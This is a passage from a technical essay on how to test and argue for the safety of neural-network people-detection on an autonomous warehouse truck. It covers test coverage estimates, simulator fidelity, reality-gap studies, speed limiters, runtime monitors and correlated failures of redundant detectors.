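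All these figures depend on how engineers define a type. Grouping the stepladder with several other odd encounters under "unusual posture" lowers the estimate without changing anything in the warehouse. If they sort encounters so finely that no two match, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100%. The estimate should therefore use the scenarios on the test list as its types.

The method assumes that future encounters come from the same mixture as the recorded ones, so it fails when conditions change. July's recordings contain nobody in a hooded winter coat, and the number of encounter types that occurred once in July cannot be used to predict how many people will wear such coats in December.

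Clustered sightings also distort the estimate. If an electrician carries a long ladder across the aisle ten times in one afternoon, ladders count as a type seen ten times, even though all ten sightings come from one chance event. Fewer types then occur exactly once, so the estimate is too low.

Something similar happens with text, where words depend on their neighbours. *Forking* (2026) used the method to predict how often a piece of text would follow a context that it had never followed in the training data. The predictions were between 6% and 14% too low. *Forking* found a similar shortfall after splitting the training data in two, so a difference between training and validation data was not the only cause. An error of that size would hardly matter for the truck, but a new night shift could cause a much larger one.

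### Chosen scenarios against random ones

Testers could avoid the problem of lists by drawing encounters at random from real use. This gives a miss rate directly, but it is slow. Zhao and colleagues used a model adapted from earlier work on software testing to examine whether it also improves the truck's safety less than testing from a list does.

In the model, all of a system's failures come from one failure region, a set of situations with a total probability of q in real use. If a test lands in the region, the developer repairs the fault completely and adds no new one. After t random tests, the fault survives with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability is

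q × (1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario tests, let dᵢ be the chance that one run of scenario i reveals the fault, and tᵢ the number of runs of that scenario. The expected failure probability is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

If the fault is equally easy to find in every scenario, runs of chosen scenarios work better than random ones only when each is more likely to reveal the fault. Motion blur might be such a fault for the truck, since it can spoil the image of any person. Staging difficult scenes would help only if they produced more blur than ordinary work does.

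If instead the fault lies inside one scenario and testers divide their runs equally among n scenarios, the result depends on how common that scenario is. Chosen scenarios do better if it makes up much less than 1/n of real encounters. Random tests do better if it makes up much more, because the chosen tests then waste most of their runs elsewhere. (The paper's last sentence on this case names the wrong winner, but its formulas are clear.)

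For the truck, take 20 scenarios and 2,000 runs, which gives each scenario 100. The dividing line is then 5% of encounters. Each fault in the table causes a miss in one encounter out of 10,000:

| Where the fault lies | Share of encounters | Chance that random tests find it | Chance that scenario tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching people | 0.1% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| Upright people in normal light | 90% | 18% | 1.1% |
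| A pose that nobody listed | 0.1% | 18% | 0% |

The last row goes beyond the model, in which the scenarios leave no gaps.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. They say there is no formal proof for the common belief that scenario testing is better at finding faults, and that random testing can do better under conditions that aren't especially unusual. However, their example puts scenario testing at a disadvantage by dividing the runs equally. Testers who give more runs to common scenarios lose less in the second row of the table, but have a smaller advantage in the first.

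There is still a good case for testing a learned component with chosen scenarios. Training data are scarcest for rare situations, so a network's faults are likely to be concentrated there, which is when chosen scenarios work better than random tests. Testers can also replay a failed scenario after retraining and vary one condition at a time to find the cause. A random test that ends in a miss gives the developer one example, perhaps after months of waiting. It seems sensible to use chosen scenarios first to find and repair faults, then test the finished version on random encounters to measure the remaining risk.

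### Many repairs, little less risk

How much safer the truck becomes after a developer repairs 60 faults depends on how often those faults would have caused a miss.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1984 study by Ed Adams of faults in IBM software. It is the source of Littlewood and Strigini's figure of about a third for faults that cause an error only once in 5,000 years, but Zhao and colleagues put the share at over 60%. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint Adams's figures for nine major IBM products, which settle the matter. These are the averages:

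| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of the failures that a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

One third is the right figure for 5,000-year faults. The larger figure probably includes the 1,580-year faults as well, which brings the share to 61.6%.

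Repairing that 61.6% of the faults would prevent only 2.9% of the failures, while the 1.4% of faults in the bottom two rows cause 53.7% of the failures. If 100 faults in these proportions made the truck fail to detect ten people per million hours, repairing the 62 that cause failures least often would only reduce that to about 9.7.

Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their tests from expected use. They calculate that a repair prompted by such tests lengthens the time between failures 21 times as much as one prompted by coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through a program. The calculation assumes that coverage testing finds rare and frequent faults equally easily, and the most frequent class of faults accounts for about three quarters of the 21. The result is more convincing as evidence that tests drawn from expected use work better than as an estimate of how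 much better they work.

Repairs can also cause new failures. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. Retraining an AI system to correct one fault may likewise introduce others.

However, rare faults matter more for safety functions than for office software. The truck's goal of one miss per million hours equals one miss in 114 years, so a single 5,000-year fault uses up about 2% of the allowance, and 44 such faults use up all of it. The strictest SIL 4 target allows one failure in roughly 114,000 years, which makes a single 5,000-year fault 23 times too frequent.

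Adams studied conventional programs, so a network's blind spots may not follow the same pattern. In a mailing-list post, *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) calls the data set "tiny" but notes that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. Without that record, nobody could have worked out how often each fault caused a failure.

### When to stop testing

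Many test teams stop when they reach a coverage target, such as testing every pair of conditions. This assumes that no serious fault requires three conditions at once. Zhao and colleagues give other reasons why such targets lack credibility, including arbitrary steps for continuous quantities and redundant or biased scenarios.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 has a criterion based on driving without a hazardous event. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives it as

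required distance = −ln(α) / A

where A is the accepted rate of hazardous events and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is only just bad enough to fail. Using hours instead of distance, with A at one per million hours and α at 5%, the truck needs 3 million hours, the same as under the zero-failure bound. One hazardous event before the end means that the truck has failed the test. The rule assumes that the test covers enough of the known and unknown hazardous scenarios, which for road vehicles means that engineers must also justify the choice of routes. Three million hours in bright, tidy warehouses would satisfy the formula but not the assumption.

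Under other rules, testers stop when more tests seem unlikely to reveal much. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes one such rule for driving tests in interactive simulators. Testers look at a recent window of runs and may stop when coverage has nearly stopped growing, few new kinds of failure have appeared and the uncertainty about the failure probability is small. There must also be no unexplained gaps in the required categories, and only a few runs can have errors caused by the simulator. The testers set the tolerances.

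This seems a reasonable way to decide when to stop one set of tests, but meeting the conditions doesn't show that a truck is safe. A truck that misses one person in ten can meet them once its testers have measured that rate precisely. A quiet window can also occur before a rare fault has appeared. If a fault causes one miss in 10,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in a window of 1,000 random runs.

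Teams that repair faults as they test can instead use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement. Cobb and Mills describe testers who do this with cases drawn from expected use. One project reached a certified reliability of 0.9978, or about one failure in 455 cases, with 989 test cases. But the testers saw 36 failures during testing, or one in 27 cases. The certified figure therefore depends on the repairs having worked and on the trend continuing, both of which are hard to assume for a retrained network.

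Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept, but they leave the details to future work. One way to decide is to keep testing until the weighted sum, which adds the upper bounds for the listed scenarios to the whole unlisted share, falls below the goal. This assumes that the shares are accurate and stay accurate. For the truck, the sum is 10.5 in 10,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. Its testers would do better to keep recording encounters and extending the list than to repeat scenarios that the network already passes.

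## When can simulated and staged dangers stand in for real ones?

Testers can't put real people in front of a moving truck, so they replace part of the situation, such as the warehouse with a computer model or the worker with a dummy. The results apply to the real truck only if the replacement leads to the same outcomes. A simulator's fidelity is how closely its results match those in the real world, and engineers call the remaining difference the reality gap.

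### What each substitute reproduces

In a simulation, the truck's own software drives a virtual truck among virtual shelves and workers. Testers can run thousands of dangerous encounters overnight and change one condition at a time. The simulation lacks any condition its makers did not know about or did not model, such as dust on the camera lens.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to a simulator. A train builder could connect a train's braking computer to a simulated railway and check that the computer sends the brake command in time when many messages arrive at once. The test includes the real processor's delays, but the simulator still calculates the sensor signals.

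In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the whole machine moves while its network receives simulated pictures. The truck could drive through an empty hall, using its real brakes and tyres on a real floor, while the pictures show a warehouse full of people. Mixed reality adds simulated objects to live sensor data. The truck's own camera could film the aisle, including its dust and reflections, with only a simulated crouching worker added to the images.

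Developers can also test the network alone on synthetic or altered images. A railway developer with no footage of people on snowy tracks could generate some, or add snow to summer pictures. The developer can make as many of these rare scenes as they want, but testing the network on them doesn't show whether the train would stop. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) also warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that real and synthetic inputs can look similar but produce different responses inside a network.

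Fault injection means corrupting a signal on purpose. If a crane has a camera that detects people under the load, testers might freeze its picture for half a second or black out one corner. They learn how the crane responds to that fault, but not how often the fault occurs. The injected fault may also be easier to handle than a real one, since software can recognise a black corner more easily than a greasy smear on the lens.

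Recorded data contain real light, dirt and people. A network that detects obstacles on railway tracks could process years of video from drivers' cabs in a few days. But a recording doesn't change in response to the network's decisions. If the network would have braked two seconds before the driver, every later frame shows the train closer to the obstacle than it would have been. The recording can show when the network first detects the obstacle, but not whether the train would have stopped in time.

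Staged trials with dummies test everything from the camera to the brakes on the real floor. But a dummy doesn't hesitate or jump back, and it may be easier or harder for the network to detect than a person. Testers can safely check for a difference in detection by having a colleague crouch at several distances from a parked truck, then putting the dummy in the same places. This comparison leaves out the blur from a moving camera. A few of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed simulated bad weather in chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray.

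### Small errors near the limit

A simulator doesn't have to be perfect, but a small error matters when the outcome is close. From its top speed of 2 metres per second, the simulated truck needs 2 metres to stop. Suppose the real truck's computer takes a tenth of a second longer and its worn brakes slow it at only 1.5 m/s²:

| Truck | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
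| As simulated | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 2.00 m |
| Slower computer | 0.6 s | 2 m/s² | 2.20 m |
| Worn brakes | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2.33 m |
| Both | 0.6 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2.53 m |

If the network reports a worker 2.5 metres away, the truck stops in time when only one of the two errors is present but hits the worker when both are. An engineer who checked the errors separately would have judged each harmless.

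Errors in simulated sensors are harder to express in metres. The simulator has to calculate how light reflects off a wet floor, scatters inside the lens and affects the camera's automatic exposure when a truck turns towards an open loading door. A simulated image can convince an engineer even if it lacks the glare that would hide a worker from a real camera.

Human behaviour is probably the hardest part to simulate, because it changes in response to the machine. A simulated worker follows a script or a statistical model of how people walked before the truck arrived. Real workers who have seen the truck stop a hundred times may step out closer in front of it. A good safety record could therefore make real encounters more dangerous than simulated ones.

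### A reactor close to an accident

Process plants face a more basic problem, because engineers validate their models in normal operation but need them for accidents. Suppose a neural network shows a reactor's operators a green or red status. Its developers want to know whether the status would turn red early enough in a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat. The plant has never had a runaway, so they use a simulator fitted to years of data from normal operation between 150 and 170 °C.

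Chemists often describe how the speed of a reaction, k, depends on temperature with the Arrhenius equation:

k = A × e^(−B/T)

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, and engineers choose the constants A and B to fit their measurements. Suppose two models agree exactly at 160 °C, but B is 10,000 in the first and 12,000 in the second:

| Temperature | Reaction speed in the second model, compared with the first |
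|---|---|
| 150 °C | 10% lower |
| 160 °C | equal |
| 170 °C | 11% higher |
| 220 °C | 75% higher |

Noise in the plant's data could hide a difference of 10%, so both models might pass validation. At 220 °C, the second model predicts that the reaction releases heat 75% faster than the first does, which leaves the operators much less time. Both models may also leave out things that happen only in an accident, such as the liquid boiling or foaming, a second reaction starting, or a temperature sensor reaching the top of its range and staying there.

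If the developers also trained the network on this simulator, the training and the test contain the same error. A perfect score then shows only that the network has learned how the simulator behaves.

Developers can reduce the problem by measuring the reaction at high temperature with a small sample in a strong laboratory vessel. They can also repeat the test with every plausible value of B and accept the network only if it turns red in time in the worst case. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating a verdict as unresolved when plausible errors in the simulation could change it. For the reactor, that seems much safer than reporting a pass based only on the best-fitting model.

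### The same tests in simulation and reality

The most direct check is to run the same test in simulation and on the real machine and compare the outcomes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. In one example, the program also worked on the robot for 8 of 10 tasks. Lambertenghi and colleagues found the same research gap among 235 studies of automated driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

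*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) is an early comparison of whole driving systems in simulation and reality, using a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Three types of neural network steered the car by camera. While it drove, the researchers corrupted the camera's pictures with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, each at five levels. They also tried adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to mislead a network. The cars drove 642 laps, half of them in simulation.

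With corrupted pictures, the simulated and physical cars did equally well in 165 of 285 tests, or 58%. The physical car did worse in 76 tests and the simulated one in 44. The gap was particularly large with changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, where the simulated cars completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the road and the physical cars only seven. Under adversarial attacks, by contrast, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 tests and the physical car in none, perhaps because noise in real pictures disrupts the calculated changes.

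Comparing only the networks' outputs would have hidden the problem. In ordinary driving, the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, but the cars' paths differed significantly.

The danger of relying on simulated passes is clearest in 86 tests in which the simulated car completed its lap without a failure, but the physical car failed in 25, or 29%. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict these failures from the network's uncertainty in simulation, which they measured by how much its outputs varied when they switched off random parts of it. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the tests on the physical car would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures. A developer who followed this rule would skip the other 44 physical tests and miss four failures in which the car left the track and couldn't get back. Those four are 9% of the skipped tests, though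 Stocco and colleagues describe them as 5% of all 86.

The simulator may not account for all of the disagreement. Each test ran only once in each environment, so ordinary variation between laps may explain some of it. The researchers also trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared more types of test with another small car. One driving system was a camera network that had learned from real pictures, and the other used a laser-based depth sensor and conventional planning software. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road:

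| Driving system and course | Reality | Software simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, simulated objects in real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

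The same simulator underestimated the camera system's performance on the difficult course and overestimated it in the unfamiliar room, so no single safety margin could correct both errors. When the researchers gave the planning software the exact positions of the obstacles, the physical laser-guided car completed all eight runs. Its four earlier failures had therefore come from errors in perception, not in steering or braking.

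Mixed reality looks promising for the truck because it matched the real failure counts in every row, but the samples are so small that the match could be partly luck. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

The simulated car also turned too sharply, with a turning radius 45% too small to the left and 14% too small to the right. The researchers suspect that the model was calibrated on right turns, which would be a small version of the reactor problem.

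*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested disturbances on both a simulated and a physical robot. Almost a third (28) of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail had looked harmless in simulation. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), participating engineers found that simulated failures matched those they had seen on real robots, but one engineer would still retest on the real machine.

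Using a second simulator doesn't settle the question, because two simulators can share an error. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a more detailed one and found that they mostly agreed on passes. Both showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. (The paper says that the simple simulator more often missed failures than produced false ones, but its own percentages imply the opposite.)

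What testers count as success also matters. In the paired runs of *SimVerity* (2026), a check for task completion could fail every time while a check of the final physical effect never failed, a difference that a single score would have hidden. For the truck, testers should compare separately whether the network detected the worker and whether the truck stopped.

### Comparing failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to state how well a simulator reproduces risk, which they call Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers estimate the failure rate from real scenarios, θ̂ᵣ, and from simulated ones, θ̂ₛ. They choose a tolerance ε and an accepted level of doubt α. The simulator qualifies if

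Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. A simulator produces 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios, or 2.25%, so the difference is 1.15 percentage points. The standard error is 0.81 points for the real rate and 0.33 for the simulated one. For the difference, it is

√(0.81² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.88 percentage points

The tolerance is 2 points and the required probability is 95%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the rates agree within the tolerance is only 83%, so the simulator fails. The example continues with two more attempts:

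| Simulated scenarios | Near misses | Simulated rate | Probability of agreement within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000, after improving the simulator | 58 | 2.90% | just over 95% |

Most of the improvement in the second row comes from the simulated rate happening to rise, not from the additional runs. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84%, and unlimited runs to about 85%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios, and more simulation can't reduce that part.

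After the simulator qualifies, the testers run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval estimates only the simulator's rate, and the 3.4% measured in reality lies outside it. Developers who keep adjusting a simulator until it passes may fit it to chance features of the 500 scenarios, so they need new real data for the final check.

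Simulated and physical tests can also have similar failure rates but different failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In Stocco and colleagues' tests with corrupted pictures, the simulated cars completed 31% of the laps without leaving the road and the physical cars 28%, but the severity of the outcome differed in 42% of the tests.

### Why rare failures weaken the measure

The truck is allowed to miss only one person in 10,000, so a tolerance of 2 percentage points is 200 times its permitted miss rate. A smaller tolerance doesn't help much, because a small real sample will usually contain no misses. A truck that misses people at the permitted rate has a 95% chance of missing no one in 500 real encounters.

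Suppose the truck misses no one in 500 encounters and the simulator also produces no misses. Both estimated rates and their standard errors are then zero, so the formula gives certain agreement. But a truck that misses one person in 1,000, ten times the limit, has a 61% chance of getting through 500 encounters without a miss. The simulator could therefore qualify even if it left out the danger that makes the truck unacceptable.

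Zhao and colleagues recognise this weakness and note that the normal approximation no longer works when failures are rare. Failing the check is useful evidence that the simulator is faulty or the real sample is unusual, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. Testers need to combine a pass with reasons to trust the physical models and the way developers built the simulator. Zhao and colleagues leave a Bayesian method for combining this evidence to future work. Testers could establish whether the simulator is trustworthy with 30,000 real encounters without a failure, but those would already show that the truck meets its goal without any simulator.

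### Missing dangers and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues consider false alarms, meaning simulated failures that never occur in reality, potentially tolerable, but they consider it catastrophic if a real danger is missing from the simulator. An engineer who sees a simulated truck hit a worker can restage the scene with a dummy and find that the real truck stops. But engineers usually have no reason to restage a scene in which the simulated truck stops, because the simulation was supposed to save that work, so they may not discover that the real truck fails to stop until it injures someone.

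False alarms still do harm. A developer might make the network worse at detecting real people by retraining it to handle an effect that exists only in the simulator. Engineers who have investigated fifty false alarms may also take the next failure less seriously.

Testers should therefore report failures that occur only in simulation separately from those that occur only in reality. Suppose they run 1,000 scenes both ways. The truck passes 950 in both versions, fails 10 in both, fails another 10 only in simulation, and fails 30 only in reality. The simulator agrees with reality in 96% of scenes but reveals only 10 of the 40 real failures.

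Testers can allow for a simulator's errors by setting a stricter pass mark in simulation. If the network must report a simulated worker at 3.5 metres instead of 2.5, testers can tolerate a simulator that overestimates the detection distance by up to a metre. Lambertenghi and colleagues support stricter criteria where false confidence is the more serious error, provided testers also report the extra false alarms. But no pass mark helps if the simulator leaves out a danger, such as a worker carrying a mirror.

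### Near misses as a check on the simulator

Near misses are useful because they are common enough to appear in a small sample. Suppose the network reports the worker between 2.5 and 3.5 metres away in one encounter out of 50, so the truck stops with little room to spare. Then 500 real encounters should contain about ten near misses, but probably no misses.

Testers can rebuild each of the ten near misses in the simulator, with the same light, truck speed and position of the worker. If the network reported the worker at 3 metres in the real event but at 6 metres in the simulator, the simulator lacks whatever nearly caused the accident. Engineers can then look for the cause, perhaps dust or glare, and add it. They should set some near misses aside to check the improved simulator.

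Ordinary encounters help too, because every detection has a distance that testers can compare. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method called Sim2Val, which uses paired measurements and a statistical technique known as control variates. In its simplest form, the technique corrects a simulated average by the error found in a smaller set of paired tests:

corrected average = simulated average over many scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

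Suppose the simulated detection distance averages 6.5 metres over 100,000 scenes. Testers physically restage 100 randomly chosen scenes and find that the real distance is 0.6 metres shorter on average, so the corrected average is 5.9 metres. If the differences between the simulated and real distances for each scene have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the correction has a standard error of 0.05 metres. If the real distances themselves have a standard deviation of 2 metres, achieving the same precision without the simulator would take 1,600 physical tests.

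This works well for estimating an average distance but not the miss rate, because 100 pairs will rarely contain a miss. Near misses can reveal errors in the simulator only if actual misses have similar causes. As with splitting, near misses won't reveal the problem if the network never recognises someone carrying a mirror. The truck's own log won't contain that person at all, so testers also need recordings from fixed cameras.

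## How can machine design reduce what the AI must prove?

The truck's network must miss no more than one person in 10,000 because so far nothing else stops the truck. Neither staged tests nor simulation can easily show that a network is this reliable. But engineers can change the machine or the warehouse so that they have to prove much less about the network. If a simple part that they can check by established methods keeps people safe, most of the network's errors only cause delays.

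With a second safeguard on the truck, the rate of dangerous misses becomes

misses per hour = encounters per hour × P(safeguard fails) × P(network misses the person, given that the safeguard failed)

If engineers lower either of the first two factors, the network's miss rate can be higher.

### A fence, a laser scanner and a lower speed

If a fence with gates keeps out 99% of the people who would have stepped into the truck's path, encounters occur once per 10,000 hours instead of once per 100.

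Engineers can also add a conventional safety channel, a separate sensor with its own connection to the brakes that the network can't override. For the truck, this could be a laser scanner, which measures distance by timing a laser beam's reflections and stops the truck when anything comes within 2.5 metres. The scanner doesn't have to tell a person from a pallet, so a short fixed program is enough. Suppose the scanner fails to stop the truck in one encounter out of 1,000.

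| Design | Encounters per million hours in which only the network can stop the truck | Share that the network may miss | Clean staged encounters needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Fence | 100 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Scanner | 10 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Fence and scanner | 0.1 | all | none |

With the scanner, the network only has to cut the risk by a factor of ten. With both safeguards, the truck meets its goal even if the network detects no one.

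The fence shortens testing only when the encounters are staged. With the fence, a real encounter happens on average once per 10,000 hours, so waiting for 300 of them takes 3 million hours, as long as waiting for 30,000 took without the fence.

Both safeguards also change which people the network has to detect. Anyone still inside the fence is probably there to fix or pick up something, and may well be crouching. Without the fence, ten crouching people per million hours stepped into the truck's path. If the fence keeps none of them out, a network that can't recognise crouching people still misses ten per million hours. The staged encounters must therefore follow the new operational profile, in which one person in ten crouches.

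The scanner's beam typically sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it can pass under a worker leaning out from a shelf. If most of the scanner's failures have this cause, the 30 staged encounters must show people leaning out.

Lowering the truck's speed near aisles also gives the network more time to detect a worker. At 1 metre per second, the truck can stop half a metre short of a worker if the network reports them at 1.25 metres, instead of the 2.5 metres needed at full speed. If a worker comes into view 4 metres away, the network has 2.75 seconds to report them, compared with 0.75 at full speed. The permitted miss rate is still one in 10,000, but it is easier to meet because later reports now count as in time. The truck can also stop for someone who steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead, which it could not do at full speed with any sensor. However, the slower truck spends more hours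 among people to do the same work.

### Limiting the AI's commands

If the network also chooses the truck's speed, engineers can put a limiter between the network and the motor. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes such a limiter for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and machines carry them out. It uses a control barrier function, written h, which is positive while the machine is safely inside its limits and zero at the boundary. The limiter picks the command closest to the one the AI asked for that satisfies

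rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. As h shrinks, the rule lets it fall only more and more slowly, so it never drops below zero.

For the truck, h could be the distance d to a stationary worker, minus the half metre that the truck must leave. Driving at speed v reduces h by v metres per second, so the rule becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.5). With γ at 1 per second and a network that always asks for 2 m/s, the limiter works like this:

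| Distance to the worker | Highest speed allowed | Speed sent to the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 5.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee holds however badly the network drives, provided the brakes are strong enough. Following the limit with γ at 1 takes at most 2 m/s² of braking, the most the truck can manage, but with γ at 2 it takes up to 4 m/s². The model must also be right about the worker, who might walk towards the truck. *Safe-SDL* points out that the theory also assumes continuous observation and control, whereas real equipment receives separate commands and can drift between them. At full speed, the truck travels a metre during its half-second reaction time, before it starts to slow down.

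The limiter must also have enough control over the machine to keep it safe. In a chemical reactor, limiting the heating cannot stop the temperature from rising once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The limiter therefore has to act before that point, at a lower temperature.

### Switching to a backup controller

A checker can examine the AI's whole plan instead of correcting each command, and switch to a simple backup if the plan is unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022), a learned planner proposes a robot's next movements. A safety layer calculates which positions the robot could reach by following them and checks those positions for collisions. If it finds a danger, it tries to adjust the plan, and if that fails, the robot carries out a failsafe manoeuvre. The safety layer works even with an untrained planner.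 However, it estimates the robot's behaviour from data, so its guarantee depends on those data being accurate, and worn brakes could invalidate them.

The checker should allow a movement only if the truck can still stop safely afterwards. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) explains that checking only the next movement is not enough, because a collision may already be unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the truck needs 2 metres to stop and is driving at full speed towards a worker 2.1 metres away. Driving on for another tenth of a second brings it to 1.9 metres without hitting anyone, but it will now hit the worker whatever it does. The paper applied its method to as many as four robot arms at once, with more than 30 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and transferred the learned movements from simulation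 to a real industrial robot.

Limiters and backups can remove nearly all the burden of proof from a network that controls a machine. They help much less with a network that detects people, because the limiter or checker needs people's positions as input. If those positions come from the truck's camera network, the limiter or checker will also miss any worker the network misses. Its guarantee becomes useful when a simpler sensor, such as the laser scanner, measures the distance to people.

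### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Where no simpler sensor can do the job, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network or its inputs and triggers a safe response. Some monitors are easy to build, such as a light meter that detects when the aisle is darker than the operating domain allows. It's much harder to build one that detects when a picture shows something unlike the training data.

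The National Academies recommend that every learned component have such a novelty detector, but warn that it will never be perfect. The detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones. However, deep networks represent only what their training task required. If the truck's network was trained on a task that did not require representing reflections, it may represent a person behind a large mirror in the same way as an empty aisle, and the detector would then find nothing unusual.

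Developers can estimate how well a monitor works by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data and counting how many of them it flags. For the truck, they might leave out people on ladders and people carrying boxes. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of them. If it also flags 90% of the ten crouching people per million hours whom the network misses, one per million hours will still go undetected, which is just within the goal. But the National Academies note that the estimate holds only if the objects left out are representative of the new ones the machine will encounter, and nobody can check this before the machine is in use. A monitor that flags 90% of the people on ladders or carrying boxes may therefore do much worse with mirrors.

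False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it checks one scene per second and wrongly flags one familiar scene in 1,000, the truck makes 3.6 needless stops per hour. Reducing that to one per eight-hour shift would require wrongly flagging only one scene in 28,800. Lowering the monitor's sensitivity would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more people who look unfamiliar to the AI.

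*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a project for Hitachi that tested several such protections together on a simulated robot arm. The arm learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways. Fraunhofer IKS surrounded the learned controller with an "AI Safety Envelope" of self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures, and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further, which suggests that they caught different errors. The institute doesn't report the shares, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had followed the real operational profile and ended safely, they would have shown only that fewer than about one in 3,300 ends in danger.

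### Why a second detector disappoints

Another obvious protection is a second network, so that the truck stops if either one detects a person. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard and each network misses half of those, but neither misses anyone else. Each has an average miss rate of 0.5%. Multiplying the two averages predicts

0.005 × 0.005 = 2.5 joint misses per 100,000 encounters

which would meet the truck's goal four times over. But both networks face the same hard encounters, so the true figure is

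0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 joint misses per 100,000 encounters

This is a hundred times the prediction and 25 times the truck's limit. The second network has only halved the miss rate.

Littlewood and Strigini give this explanation for separately written programs. Even if two teams work completely independently, some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other program fails as well. The mathematics is short. If a(x) and b(x) are the two detectors' chances of missing the person in encounter x, and p_A and p_B are their average miss rates, then

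P(both miss) = average of a(x) × b(x) = p_A × p_B + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the same encounters tend to be hard for both.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After an acceptance test of 200 cases, every program ran on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent.

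Any bad habits that students shared from studying at the same university don't explain the result. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed in every one of those cases. If their failures were independent, this pair would be expected to fail together less than once in the million cases. Some of the mistakes were in geometry. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 180 degrees, but forgot that an angle of zero also means a straight line.

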